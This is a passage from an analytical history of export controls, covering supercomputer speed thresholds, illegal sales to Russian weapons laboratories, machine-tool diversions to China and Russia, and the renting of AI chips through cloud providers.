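In 1992 a computer needed an export licence if it exceeded 195 MTOPS, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006). The Clinton administration raised its definition of a supercomputer from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993. The government's arms control agency objected, and the limit fell to 1,500 in February 1994, according to *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector* (Johnston, 1998).

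In January 1996 the administration sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies needed no licence, and a second group, which included South America, needed one only above 10,000 MTOPS. Iran, North Korea and five other countries could buy almost nothing. Most of the argument concerned tier 3, which included China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. There the limit depended at first on whether the buyer was civilian or military:

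| Change announced or issued | Civilian buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) | Military buyers in tier 3 (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years because ordinary computers were improving quickly. Arms Control Today's *Congress Considers Tightening Export Controls for Supercomputers* (1997) noted that a new desktop computer reached about 200 MTOPS, roughly the speed that had defined a supercomputer in 1991. By 2004 new desktops ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Some were fast enough that a Chinese university would have needed a licence to buy them in 1996.

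Officials set the limits according to what manufacturers were about to sell. They based the July 1999 figures on servers that Intel's customers expected to build a year later. The 2002 limit matched a popular server containing 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

GAO objected that wide availability did not make a computer harmless. Engineers had designed the Joint Strike Fighter on computers rated at 4,000 to 6,000 MTOPS, and submarine designers had used one rated at about 21,000 MTOPS. The administration itself acknowledged in a 1999 report to Congress that computers in the newly freed range had significant military uses and would have needed controls if they had been harder to get. In 2002 GAO again asked for a more thorough justification.

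By 2001 GAO, the Defense Science Board and a Washington research institute had all recommended giving up MTOPS. President Clinton said in January 2001 that he supported ending the controls, but a law he had signed in November 1997 required him to keep them. In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's computer provisions. In December 2005 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser successor to CoCom, adopted a new measure called weighted teraflops. It counted trillions of additions and multiplications per second on numbers at least 64 bits long. The new measure was more modern, but a limit based on it would still need regular increases.

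The licensing rules held up some purchases. The American manufacturer Cray applied in 1990 to sell India a supercomputer, and the deal collapsed in 1993 after a long review. India built its own machine and offered it for sale as a competitor to Cray's. Johnston reports that industry called this a horror story, while supporters of strict controls argued that the wait had slowed India's secret nuclear weapons work. The supporters were probably right that India lost time, but neither side estimated how much its weapons programme had depended on the computer.

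### Joining small computers together

Buyers could also get around a limit on single machines by connecting several. In *High-Performance Computing* (1994), Seymour Goodman, Levin and colleagues considered which parts of a fast computer a government could realistically control. Goodman had studied Soviet computing since the 1970s, and one of his Russian co-authors, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, a nuclear weapons laboratory.

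They thought ordinary processors were a poor target for controls. Manufacturers had made them in volumes of 100,000 or more, dealers sold them outside the CoCom countries, and tens or hundreds would fit in a suitcase. The transputer, a British processor with built-in links to other transputers, was especially hard to control. Its makers had produced more than a million, and Russian factories could make the circuit boards to hold them.

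Specialised parts were easier to control than ordinary ones. Intel's iPSC/860 parallel computer used ordinary processors, memory and disks, but needed custom chips to pass messages between the processors. Intel made those chips itself, so a buyer would have had trouble finding them elsewhere. The computer was also "all but useless" without Intel's system software, which had taken hundreds of person-years to develop.

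The same paper describes a cluster of IBM RS/6000 workstations, which IBM advertised as having replaced a Cray supercomputer at an American weapons laboratory. Nearly 100,000 of these workstations were in use worldwide. Some of the software for running one program across a cluster was already in the public domain, including a package from the US government's Oak Ridge laboratory. By 2000, according to GAO, anyone could get the operating software for a cluster from the internet. The software had therefore become harder to control within a few years, although a weapons designer still needed programs and test data for the simulation itself.

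Goodman and two colleagues developed the argument in *Building on the Basics* (1995), a study for the Commerce and Defense departments. They listed six things that affected how easily a government could control a computer:

- its speed
- how easily the owner could upgrade it
- its size
- the number sold
- whether the manufacturer sold it directly or through resellers
- the price of the most basic version

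They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already beyond control and that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. The administration relied heavily on the study when it set the 1996 limits.

GAO found little evidence behind these figures. In the study, the number of units at which computers became hard to track ranged from 200 to several thousand, and there was no estimate of what better tracking would cost. GAO's own inquiries suggested that tier 3 countries could not readily buy computers above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions. American companies dominated the market, and two of their three Japanese competitors said they had made no sales to those countries.

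GAO's finding showed that a buyer who was refused an American computer could not simply order one from Japan. But the buyer might still get an American computer through a reseller, and Goodman and his co-authors worried about this kind of diversion. Companies knew less about where their computers ended up as they sold more of them.

Upgrades after delivery were another worry. Johnston cites reports from 1997 that Chinese buyers had ordered computers of about 1,900 MTOPS and then added boards that raised their speed well above 2,000. When GAO asked government agencies about illegal upgrades, they offered no evidence of any. Buyers clearly could add boards in secret, but nobody established how often they did.

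Any speed threshold in AI rules has the same two weaknesses. As chips get faster, ordinary equipment crosses the threshold, and the government must either raise it or license a growing number of harmless sales. A buyer can also match a controlled machine by combining units that each fall below the threshold. A limit on combined computing power, such as the 12-million TPP threshold in the US rule of November 2026, deals with the second problem only if someone can add up all the chips a customer is using.

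### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer was civilian, and so whether many sales needed a licence. Computer export licences fell from 395 in fiscal year 1995 to 42 in 1997. During this period two American manufacturers supplied Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories.

IBM's Russian subsidiary sold a cluster of RS/6000 workstations, like the one in Sofronov's paper, to his laboratory, Arzamas-16. USIS Washington File's *IBM Unit Fined $8.5 Million for Computer Exports to Russia* (1998) reprints the Justice Department's account. IBM had first hoped to sell the laboratory a larger computer through a Russian agent, Jet InfoSystems. It applied for an American licence in February 1996 but also needed a German one, because it planned to ship from Germany. The German government refused the licence in May.

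At about that time the subsidiary began negotiating with Ofort, an affiliate of Jet, over a network of smaller computers. It arranged for laboratory employees to see a similar network at a Japanese government site. In September it sold Ofort 16 workstations and two high-speed switches for about $1.5 million, knowing they were for Arzamas-16. The equipment went by truck from the Netherlands and arrived in early October. In mid-October the Commerce Department told IBM it would not license the original computer. A subsidiary employee helped install the workstations in November.

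Ofort had declared a Russian software company, Pangea, as the end user. The New York Times found that Jet partly owned both firms, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Seek Compromise Over Disputed Computers*. Miller (1998) reported in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* that the IBM subsidiary also deceived its own head office by saying the machines were for oil-field research.

The 16 workstations together could probably reach about 10,000 MTOPS, or roughly 625 each if split evenly, so the speed limit might not have applied to any of them individually. The sale was illegal because the subsidiary had reason to believe that the laboratory would use the workstations for nuclear weapons work. The end-use control therefore covered a cluster that a limit on single machines could have missed, but it relied on the seller to admit what it knew.

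Silicon Graphics, a Californian manufacturer, sold the other laboratory, Chelyabinsk-70, four servers that together could perform about 4,400 MTOPS. The company said that Russian officials had told it the computers were for environmental science, and that it hadn't known the buyer was a nuclear site. It could easily have checked. The Wisconsin Project's *Russia’s Nuclear Labs Get U.S. Supercomputers* points out that a 1995 Commerce Department guide for exporters listed the laboratory's product line as "development of nuclear weapons". The laboratory's website described its work in similar terms.

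American officials learned of the sales from the Russian government. *U.S. Investigating Computer Exports To Russian Nuclear Weapons Labs* (Diamond, 1997) reports that Viktor Mikhailov, the atomic energy minister, announced them at a press conference on 13 January 1997. According to Physics Today, the United States might otherwise never have found out. Mikhailov had little reason to hide the purchases, because Russia said American officials had promised it supercomputers in return for signing the nuclear test ban treaty. The Clinton administration denied making such a promise. The month after the press conference, IBM's subsidiary had a seventeenth computer sent to Arzamas-16.

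The subsidiary pleaded guilty in July 1998 and paid a criminal fine of $8.5 million, the legal maximum, and a civil penalty of $171,000. The fine was about four times the subsidiary's revenue from the sales. Toshiba Machine's fine, by contrast, had been a tiny fraction of the price of its milling machines. The Commerce Department also barred the subsidiary from exporting for two years but suspended the ban. Silicon Graphics did not plead guilty until 2003. It paid a $1 million fine and a $182,000 civil penalty, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, and received a suspended three-year ban on exports to Russia.

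Russia rejected American requests for an inquiry (Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Rejects Call for Supercomputer Inquiry*, 1998) and refused to return the IBM machines. In September 1999 the two governments announced that the 16 workstations had moved to a civilian computing centre in the same town (Arms Control Today's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center*). By then the laboratory had had them for almost three years.

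The United States was more successful in China. In 1997 it discovered that a military research institute in Changsha had a Sun Microsystems computer, which a Hong Kong distributor had allegedly sold without a licence. The computer was back in the United States by November.

### What Congress required

Congress responded with a law that President Clinton signed on 18 November 1997. Before selling a tier 3 customer a computer of more than 2,000 MTOPS, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department. Officials from several agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. The department also had to visit every such computer after delivery.

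The advance notice stopped some sales. Between February 1998 and March 1999, agencies reviewed 938 proposed sales and objected to 101, according to GAO. Of the 101 licence applications that followed, the Commerce Department approved 16, refused 6 and returned the other 79 without a decision, which also blocked those sales. Nine of the objections concerned customers who had bought such computers earlier without a licence. Some exporters withdrew their applications and supplied computers below 2,000 MTOPS instead. This avoided the control lawfully, and the customer could later have connected several of the slower machines.

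The visits went less well. American companies exported 390 computers covered by the law in its first year, and officials had completed visits to 104 of them, or 27 percent:

| Country | Computers exported | Visits completed |
|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 |
| Israel | 82 | 42 |
| Russia | 33 | 21 |
| India | 29 | 20 |
| Fifteen other countries | 55 | 20 |

China accounted for most of the shortfall. It allowed no visits before June 1998, and it refused to let Americans see the 105 computers that had arrived before then. Another 82 arrived later without a Chinese end-user certificate, which American exporters did not have to obtain until 1999. In most other countries the late visits were still pending, and officials had either requested them or planned them for the following year.

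The June 1998 arrangement with China also gave the Chinese government a great deal of control. According to GAO, China interpreted the terms to mean that American requests were not binding, a Chinese ministry would carry out any inspection, and American officials could attend only if invited. China would not allow a visit more than six months after a computer arrived, so an owner who wanted to misuse a computer could wait half a year and then move it.

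The Commerce Department complained that the visits took agents away from investigations and would soon become impossible as computers grew faster and cheaper. It could not give GAO an example of another check it had missed because of the visits. But by January 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 visits, some to computers no longer fast enough to need controls. Agents still had to inspect these because the law required visits to computers above a fixed speed, which ordinary computers soon passed.

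### What an inspector could see

Teams of two agents typically spent two or three weeks in a country or group of countries. They looked for each computer's serial number, confirmed its address and asked what the owner was doing with it. They also noted whether the building seemed too heavily guarded for an ordinary business. All 104 completed visits were favourable, meaning the agents had seen the computer and found nothing inconsistent with its declared use. During another visit, still incomplete when the department reported to Congress, agents found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. The visits could therefore detect diversion when a computer had left its declared owner.

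Checks after delivery were much less useful for detecting misuse of a computer that stayed where it was. A computer running a weapons simulation looks the same from outside as one forecasting the weather. Energy Department officials told GAO it was easy to conceal what a computer was doing. Experts could examine its internal records to find out, but this would be costly and intrusive. The government mostly left exporters to monitor how the computers were used, as it had with the computer at the Kama River truck factory.

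A later GAO audit, which covered exports of all kinds, found that between fiscal years 2000 and 2002 the Commerce Department had approved 7,680 licences for countries of concern and checked 428 of them, or about 6 percent. Agents rated 62 of those checks favourable without seeing the item. In 104 cases they visited the importer's office rather than the user's. At an Indian importer of thermal cameras, for example, they had to rely on the company's account of what its customers were doing.

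Almost every licence carried conditions, but many customers had never seen them. Of 25 companies GAO visited or interviewed, only five had a copy of the conditions, and nine said the inspectors had not asked about them. Indian companies often thought "conditions" meant the terms of sale.

Better preparation could help inspectors. In February 2003, a team of government engineers spent a day learning about chipmaking tools before inspecting them in China, and established that the company was complying. Two-thirds of the agents who answered GAO's survey said that conditions on computers were easy to check. This finding is hard to reconcile with what the Energy Department had said, unless the agents were thinking mainly of conditions on a computer's location and ownership.

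Commerce Department officials said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a visit. They considered tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and information from other agencies more useful. The department also objected that GAO had overestimated how much visits were meant to help enforce licence conditions, though the department's own guidance called them the first line of defence after export. The prospect of a visit may have deterred some buyers from moving a computer, but nobody measured this.

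The inspectors' checklist included a question about whether anyone used the computer remotely, and for what purpose. One of the department's standard licence conditions barred owners from connecting the computer to a wide-area network without permission. An agent could look for a network connection during the visit, but needed the computer's records or an honest answer from the owner to learn who had logged in over it.

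## Machine tools under the Wassenaar Arrangement, 1994–2026

Machine tools stay useful much longer than computers. In 1994 an American aircraft manufacturer sold China machines that were up to 26 years old, and government experts told GAO that owners could easily update such machines with new electronics and software. If a government lets a machine tool reach the wrong buyer, that buyer may be able to use it for decades.

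That sale came just as the international rules were loosening. When CoCom dissolved that March, its former members agreed to keep controlling five-axis machine tools, but they no longer had to notify one another before a sale or get everyone's consent.

### A veto over the list, but not over sales

The Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded CoCom, and its members agreed on its founding document in July 1996. It had 33 founding members, including Russia, according to its own history. China has never joined. Members adopt common control lists and tell one another about some of the sales they approve or refuse.

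The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding text makes each export decision "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". If Germany refuses to sell a milling machine to a Chinese factory, Italy may still sell it one. Italy is expected only to inform the other members, preferably within 30 days. These notices cover only sales to countries outside the group, so the text did not require members to report refusing to sell a machine to Russia, which is a member.

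Changes to the control list need every member's agreement. GAO's *Nonproliferation* (2002) pointed out that a single member could block a decision. Russia, once CoCom's main target, is now a member and can therefore keep a machine off the list. However, members cannot stop each other from selling machines to Russia.

GAO also found that about half the members had reported their refusals late, and that some governments took up to a year to put agreed changes into national law, which gave buyers time to order from the slowest. The American government thought Russia had joined some international control groups before it had an effective export control system of its own. A former head of the Wassenaar secretariat said there had been "no spectacular results", though he thought things would be worse without the arrangement.

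Whether a machine tool is on the list depends mainly on how many axes its controller can move together along a continuous path (contouring control) and on its positioning accuracy, or how close the tool comes to the point the controller specifies. European Union rules have long covered five-axis machines with contouring control, according to *Putting the Pieces Together* by C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade. A machine with fewer axes can also need a licence if it is accurate enough, and a difference of a few thousandths of a millimetre can determine whether it does.

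A machine's accuracy is easier to falsify than its number of axes, because an inspector can count axes but needs instruments to measure accuracy. Japanese authorities suspected the manufacturer Horkos of avoiding licence applications by understating the precision of machines it exported between 2004 and 2006 (Toki and Lieggi, 2008). The machines could make car parts or components for uranium centrifuges.

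### McDonnell Douglas and CATIC

In May 1994 McDonnell Douglas applied to sell China the contents of a factory it was closing in Columbus, Ohio. The factory's machines had made parts for the B-1 bomber and the Peacekeeper missile. Nineteen of the machines, including ten with five axes, needed individual licences. The buyer was the China National Aero-Technology Import and Export Corporation (CATIC), the main purchasing agent for China's military and for much of its civil aviation.

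McDonnell Douglas valued the machines at about $5 million. It had also agreed to build 40 airliners with Chinese factories, in a programme reportedly worth $1 billion, and CATIC had written that the success of the machine sale would have "a big influence" on that programme. The declared purpose of the machines was to make parts for these airliners at a new CATIC machining centre in Beijing.

American military agencies doubted this. The Defense Intelligence Agency calculated that the machines could make far more parts than 40 airliners needed. In July the press reported that China would build only 20 of the 40. In August McDonnell Douglas assured the Defense Department that it had a firm contract for 40, although in May it had agreed in principle to amend that contract. Officials could not inspect the machining centre because it did not exist yet. The day before the licences were issued, the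 American embassy reported that CATIC had not decided where to build the centre.

The Commerce Department argued that the risk was low, because McDonnell Douglas staff would work at the centre for at least four years and China could buy similar machines elsewhere. The military agencies gave way once the licences carried 14 conditions. The most important ones fared as follows:

| Licence condition | What happened |
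|---|---|
| Keep all the machines in one place until the centre was ready | CATIC sent them to three places |
| Let McDonnell Douglas inspect them wherever they were | The company found six at an unapproved factory |
| Let an American official visit after installation | China's objections to such visits kept embassy staff away from that factory |
| Fit passwords so that controllers ran only approved programs | Never tested there, because no machine was working |
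| Fit meters and report running hours every quarter | Never tested there, for the same reason |

The factory, in Nanchang, made fighter aircraft and cruise missiles as well as motorcycles. McDonnell Douglas discovered the diversion on 24 March 1995, about five weeks after the last shipment, and reported it in writing 11 days later. Five of the six machines were still in their crates. The sixth, a large press for shaping sheet metal, was partly assembled in a new building without electricity.

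This is one of the few cases in the record where a licence condition exposed a diversion before the buyer could use the equipment. That condition was also one of the simplest, because the company only had to find out where the crates were. Officials had been less sure of the other conditions. One noted during the review that company staff could tell if a machine was making something other than airliner parts, but not whether the part was military. A meter would record only how long a machine had run, not what it had made.

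The inspector still had a commercial interest in keeping the customer happy. In August 1995 McDonnell Douglas asked permission to leave the six machines in Nanchang, where they would make parts for trainer aircraft and motorcycles. The Commerce Department refused. It had leverage because it had already suspended the licences for four large machines still in the United States. The last piece of the press reached an approved factory in Shanghai in August 1996, about 17 months after the discovery.

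Enforcement officials opened an investigation only in November 1995, after the Defense Department had asked for one. Their Los Angeles office recommended suspending CATIC's right to receive American exports, but officials at headquarters thought the evidence was too weak.

In October 1999, a federal grand jury indicted CATIC and McDonnell Douglas on a combined 16 counts, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. In May 2001, TAL Industries, an American subsidiary of CATIC, pleaded no contest to falsely certifying that the press would go to a warehouse in Beijing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *People's Republic of China Corporate Entity Waives Sovereign Immunity* (2001) lists a criminal fine of $1 million, a civil penalty of $1.32 million and a ten-year export ban for TAL. CATIC received a suspended five-year ban.

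McDonnell Douglas settled that November for $2.12 million, the most the law allowed for the alleged violations (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Imposes $2.12 Million Civil Penalty on McDonnell Douglas*, 2001). Boeing (2001), which had taken over the company, confirmed that prosecutors had dropped all the criminal charges against McDonnell Douglas. Together the penalties came to $4.44 million, a little less than the value of the machines and under half a percent of the value of the airliner programme, which made them a small deterrent to a company with that much at stake.

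Refusing the licences might only have delayed China. GAO reported that Japanese and German manufacturers were already marketing advanced machine tools there. The Commerce Department later concluded that China could buy the five-axis machines it wanted from other countries, according to *We told you so*, an American Machinist column that sides with American manufacturers. By then, American manufacturers made about 6 percent of the world's machine tools.

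### Russia after 2022

Russia imported 70 to 90 percent of its computer numerically controlled (CNC) machine tools before its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. After the invasion, the United States, the EU, Japan, Taiwan and others restricted exports to Russia. They acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where Russia could have blocked the restrictions.

Ito (2026), in *EU's Export Embargoes on Russia*, found that EU exports of the embargoed goods to Russia fell sharply and immediately, while China, India and Turkey sold Russia more of the same kinds of goods. The research institute of the Kyiv School of Economics tracks 50 types of product that Russia's arms industry needs most. By its count, the value of Russia's total imports of these products fell by more than half for an extended period.

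*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) reports that CNC machines and their components are the only one of six product groups in which Russia has increased its imports. Most now come from China, and in 2025 Russia paid nearly 300 percent more for these than China's other customers did.

The researchers warn that their estimate of the premium depends heavily on their method. Russian factories may also be buying better machines than China's other customers, and Russia was already paying a modest premium before the war. But higher prices could make the increase in imports look larger than it was. For example, Russia spent 76 percent more on Chinese ball bearings in 2024 than in 2021 but received 13 percent fewer, according to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

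*From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025), a Bank of Finland study, found that the prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by an average of 87 percent for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9 percent for buyers elsewhere (The Moscow Times, *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia*, 2025). The controls evidently made it more expensive to supply Russia's arms industry, but the industry could still buy the machines.

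The Economic Security Council of Ukraine, a campaigning research group, estimated that Russia bought $18.2 billion worth of machines, components and consumables between January 2023 and July 2024 (Kryzhnyi, 2025, *Europe and China have sold Russia US$18 billion worth of machines*). More than $14 billion of this went on components and consumables, leaving about $4 billion for machines. Chinese manufacturers supplied 62 percent of the machines by value, European ones nearly 10 percent and Taiwanese ones 9 percent, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia acquires European and Chinese machine tools worth $ 18 billion*.

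The European share was more than 10,000 machines for $405 million, or about $40,000 each. Many of these were probably fairly simple. The same researchers identified 57 machines that European companies' subsidiaries had supplied for $26.5 million, or about $465,000 each. A count that doesn't separate cheap machines from expensive ones is a poor guide to what Russian weapons factories gained.

All these figures are probably too low. Russia no longer publishes detailed trade data, its suppliers have reasons to hide their sales, and the United Arab Emirates reports nothing at this level of detail. An earlier edition of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) acknowledges that its method systematically undercounts evasion.

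### Three hundred missing lathes

The best-documented route runs from the Japanese manufacturer Tsugami through Chinese dealers. Shipments of its machines and parts to Russia rose from $2.5 million in 2021 to $62 million in 2024, according to customs records that The Insider's *Yen don't stink* examined. Only 4 of the 206 shipments in 2024 were marked as used. One Russian distributor, AMG, bought 87 percent.

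In 2025 Ukraine warned Japan that Russian forces were using Japanese machine tools. Japan's trade ministry then found that more than 300 Tsugami machines had gone missing after their sale to seven Chinese companies, and it had traced about 30 of them to Russia. *Japan says Russian military obtained banned machine tools via Chinese firms* (Prots, 2025) reports that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, made the findings public. The roughly 30 traced machines can't account for $62 million in a single year, since each would have had to cost about $2 million.

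Tsugami also has a factory in China, which makes its machines harder for Japan to control. Researchers posing as buyers for a Russian radar manufacturer asked a Chinese dealer for a Tsugami lathe. The dealer said it couldn't supply one made in Japan but offered any model from the Chinese factory, without asking who the buyer was (StateWatch's *“Lost” Machines* (2025)). China has more than 100,000 Tsugami machines, so 300 missing ones would be hard to notice without a tip.

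Sanctions on individual traders had mixed results. The United States sanctioned AMG in late 2023, and the company's revenue rose almost sixfold the following year. AMG's main supplier, Ele Technology, was registered in China seven weeks after the invasion and shipped $49 million worth of Tsugami equipment in 2024 before the United States sanctioned it that October. Losing access to the West does little harm to a company set up to trade with Russia, and its owners can register another.

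Banks have more to lose, and in December 2023 the United States threatened to punish foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. In July 2024 it reportedly sent a warning to Indian banks. India's exports to Russia of certain electronic components, navigation equipment and cameras fell from $137 million in August to $7 million in September. These goods were not machine tools, and the fall may have had other causes too, but few measures in this history appeared to work so quickly.

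Taiwanese machine tools also reached Russia. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that Taiwan tightened its export controls after the Washington Post traced more than $20 million worth of the machines to one Russian importer that supplied arms makers.

European companies can keep trading with Russia through subsidiaries abroad. A joint investigation by three news outlets named 27 companies whose subsidiaries were still supplying Russia's arms industry with products ranging from lubricants to machine tools. *Down the loophole* (Panov, 2026) reports that EU sanctions require a parent company only to make its "best efforts" to prevent this, and do not explain what those are. One Czech-owned subsidiary signed a supply contract with a Russian maker of radar and missile-guidance components in November 2025. Such trade is avoidance rather than evasion if the subsidiary's sales are lawful in its own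 country and the parent has made its "best efforts" to prevent them.

Some foreign technology also reaches Russia inside Chinese machines. In October 2026, Ukrainian military intelligence listed 30 foreign-made items at Russian arms plants. *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia’s missile makers use gear from seven countries* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that 17 of them were made outside China and that the Chinese machines used European, Japanese and Taiwanese parts. At a Moscow trade fair in 2026, a Chinese manufacturer under EU sanctions displayed a machine with a controller from Japan's Fanuc. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian state-backed outlet, says in *Russia’s War Machine Has a Western Technology Problem China Still Can’t Solve* that it is unknown how the company got the controller. Kongsberg's controllers had similarly reached Soviet factories inside other companies' machines.

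### Machines that lock when someone moves them

Japanese manufacturers have tried to make diversion harder by fitting machines with relocation detectors. If a sensor detects that the machine has been moved, the controller prevents it from starting. The owner then has to ask the manufacturer for a code, according to American Machinist's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility and Export Compliance*. The manufacturer can ask where the machine is before supplying the code.

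Mazak announced that it was fitting detectors to all its new machines to prevent resale to buyers barred by American and Japanese law. DMG Mori says it puts satellite-positioning devices on all its machines. The owner of a machine made in Japan may also have promised the trade ministry in writing not to export it without consulting the supplier. The promise lasts until the owner sells or scraps the machine, and the detector helps to enforce it. Campaigners have asked governments to make tracking devices compulsory (B4Ukraine's *Block Western CNCs, then Russia’s arsenal fails*), which suggests that many manufacturers still choose whether to fit them.

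The burden falls mostly on honest owners. According to the Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association's *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), strong vibration can also trigger the lock. A factory that rearranges its floor, or drops a machine while unloading it, may have to stop work until the manufacturer responds. Mazak's American president acknowledged that some customers might be reluctant to buy machines with detectors.

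Little public evidence shows how many diversions the detectors have prevented. A buyer who learns that a machine will lock may never try to move it, which leaves no record. The Tsugami case is the best-known failure, but it doesn't show that anyone defeated a detector. Vlasiuk said the machines in Russia could not be disabled remotely, so they may never have had a working lock. DMG Mori (2024) said that it could not rule out illegal deliveries to Russia by third parties and that it was expanding its use of the detectors.

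The design has limits. A detector works best on a machine the manufacturer has installed at a known address. When a dealer sends a new machine straight to Russia, the lock helps only if someone other than the dealer has to approve the first start. Older machines may have no detector, and Russian arms makers have bought some of these too. Militarnyi's *Moscow Acquires Used CNC Machines from China for Arms Production* shows a 2001 Tsugami machine that Ele Technology had for sale. Owners can also replace a machine's electronics, as the experts told GAO in 1996, and a lock that depends on the original controller may then stop working.

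Even a perfect relocation detector would miss a declared owner who took on military work without moving the machine. Location checks on AI chips have the same limitation.

### Parts and servicing

A licensing officer decides once, before anyone knows how the buyer will use the machine, but the manufacturer can refuse service later, whenever a part wears out or the control software needs attention. In 2025, for example, Japan ordered Tsugami to stop supporting its machines in Russia. The Japan Machine Tool Builders' Association (2024) warns owners that if they break an assurance on one machine, they may lose service on all their others. That threat is serious for a Chinese car-parts factory with fifty Japanese machines, but much less so for a Russian missile plant that lost official service in 2022.

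Such a plant can turn to independent technicians. Galika-Service, the Russian arm of a Swiss machine-tool dealer, had contracts with 87 Russian companies that were active between 2024 and late 2025. Fifty-one belonged to the defence sector, including the rifle and missile maker Kalashnikov, according to leaked company documents cited in *Western machinery at the heart of Russian arms producers like Kalashnikov* (Yurchenko, 2026). Employees searched worldwide for spare parts, and customs records show how the parts got past the sanctions.

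The 87 customers' contracts totaled only about $3 million. Even if parts cost several times their prewar price, keeping an old German or Swiss machine running is much cheaper than replacing it. Parts are also harder to police than whole machines because they are smaller, more numerous, and go to many lawful users. Allen Maggard of C4ADS nevertheless wants the EU to focus on parts, because the machines Russia imported before 2022 are already in the country.

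Control systems may be a better target than parts that wear out, because fewer companies make them. Russian engineers have written most of their programs for Siemens, Heidenhain and Fanuc systems, and Russia is still training people to use them. RBC-Ukraine reported in 2025 that Ukrainian military intelligence therefore thinks a switch to other systems is unlikely. The three manufacturers could refuse updates and replacements to any customer that can't show where its machine is. But a working controller may run for years without either, so withholding support would reduce a factory's capacity slowly, whereas the owner of a rented computer can cut a customer off at once.

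## How renting AI chips became a lawful way round the controls, 2009–2026

Cloud providers can cut off a customer immediately, but for years US law gave them little reason to do so. In 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided that renting out computing power was a service, not an export. When the United States began restricting AI chips in 2022, it controlled where the chips went and later who bought them, but not who used them over a network.

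### The cloud opinions

BIS's 2009 letter also said that an existing restriction on remote users did not apply to cloud computing. Exporters could send certain computers abroad without an individual licence if nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or over a network. The company that had asked for advice argued that a cloud assigns each job to whichever machines are free, so nobody could tell which customer was using which computer. BIS agreed that this made the restriction "impractical".

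That reasoning applies poorly to AI training. A developer that rents thousands of chips for months usually has the same machines to itself, so the provider knows which customer is using them.

Later opinions went further. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, describes a 2011 opinion under which a cloud provider did not need export licences for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. In its *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014), BIS said that letting foreigners run a program on an American server without downloading it was not an export of software, even if the user was a foreign government that would have needed a licence to receive the program.

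According to Latham & Watkins, the 2014 opinion let the online software industry grow quickly because companies did not have to treat each use by a foreign customer as a possible export. The firm notes that BIS wrote these opinions about particular facts and never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud. But by 2022, a large industry had grown up around them.

### Chip controls that followed the hardware

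The October 2022 controls covered chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and the speed of connections to other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with two models for China, the A800 and H800. They calculated about as fast as its restricted A100 and H100 but had slower connections. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 237,500 of them before BIS restricted them too, in October 2023.

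BIS tried to anticipate more of this avoidance by redesign. Its new rule also required exporters to notify the government before selling some chips just below the threshold, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Nvidia then designed the H20, which was much slower at calculation but had enough memory to run finished models very well. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States required a licence for them in April 2025.

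Chinese companies that wanted to use the restricted chips had four options. They could rent them from a cloud provider in the United States, rent them from a provider in another country, buy them for a subsidiary abroad, or smuggle them into China.

### Renting inside the United States

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, rented advanced Nvidia chips in the United States from the American company Oracle, according to a report by The Information summarised in TweakTown's *Loophole*. China Telecom reportedly made similar arrangements with other providers.

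These rentals were legal. Tan (2026) explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that a chip sold to a company in the United States for use there has not been exported, even if the company has a foreign parent. BIS therefore has no export licence in which to set conditions about users.

Much less is known about this route than about renting abroad, and public reports do not establish how many chips it involves. Tan thinks Chinese companies probably prefer other countries because American agencies can collect intelligence more easily in the United States.

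### 2,300 chips in Indonesia

The best-documented case of renting chips abroad involves INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and science. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal traced the chips INF Tech was using from California to Indonesia. Nvidia had sold them to Aivres, a server maker in Silicon Valley. Inspur, a Chinese company, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. The United States blacklisted Inspur in 2023 over alleged work on military supercomputers.

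Aivres sold 32 server racks, containing about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for around $100 million. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia...* reports that Indosat bought the racks only after securing a customer in Shanghai. Only the chips' computing power reached China, although the article describes the chips themselves as having "made their way to China".

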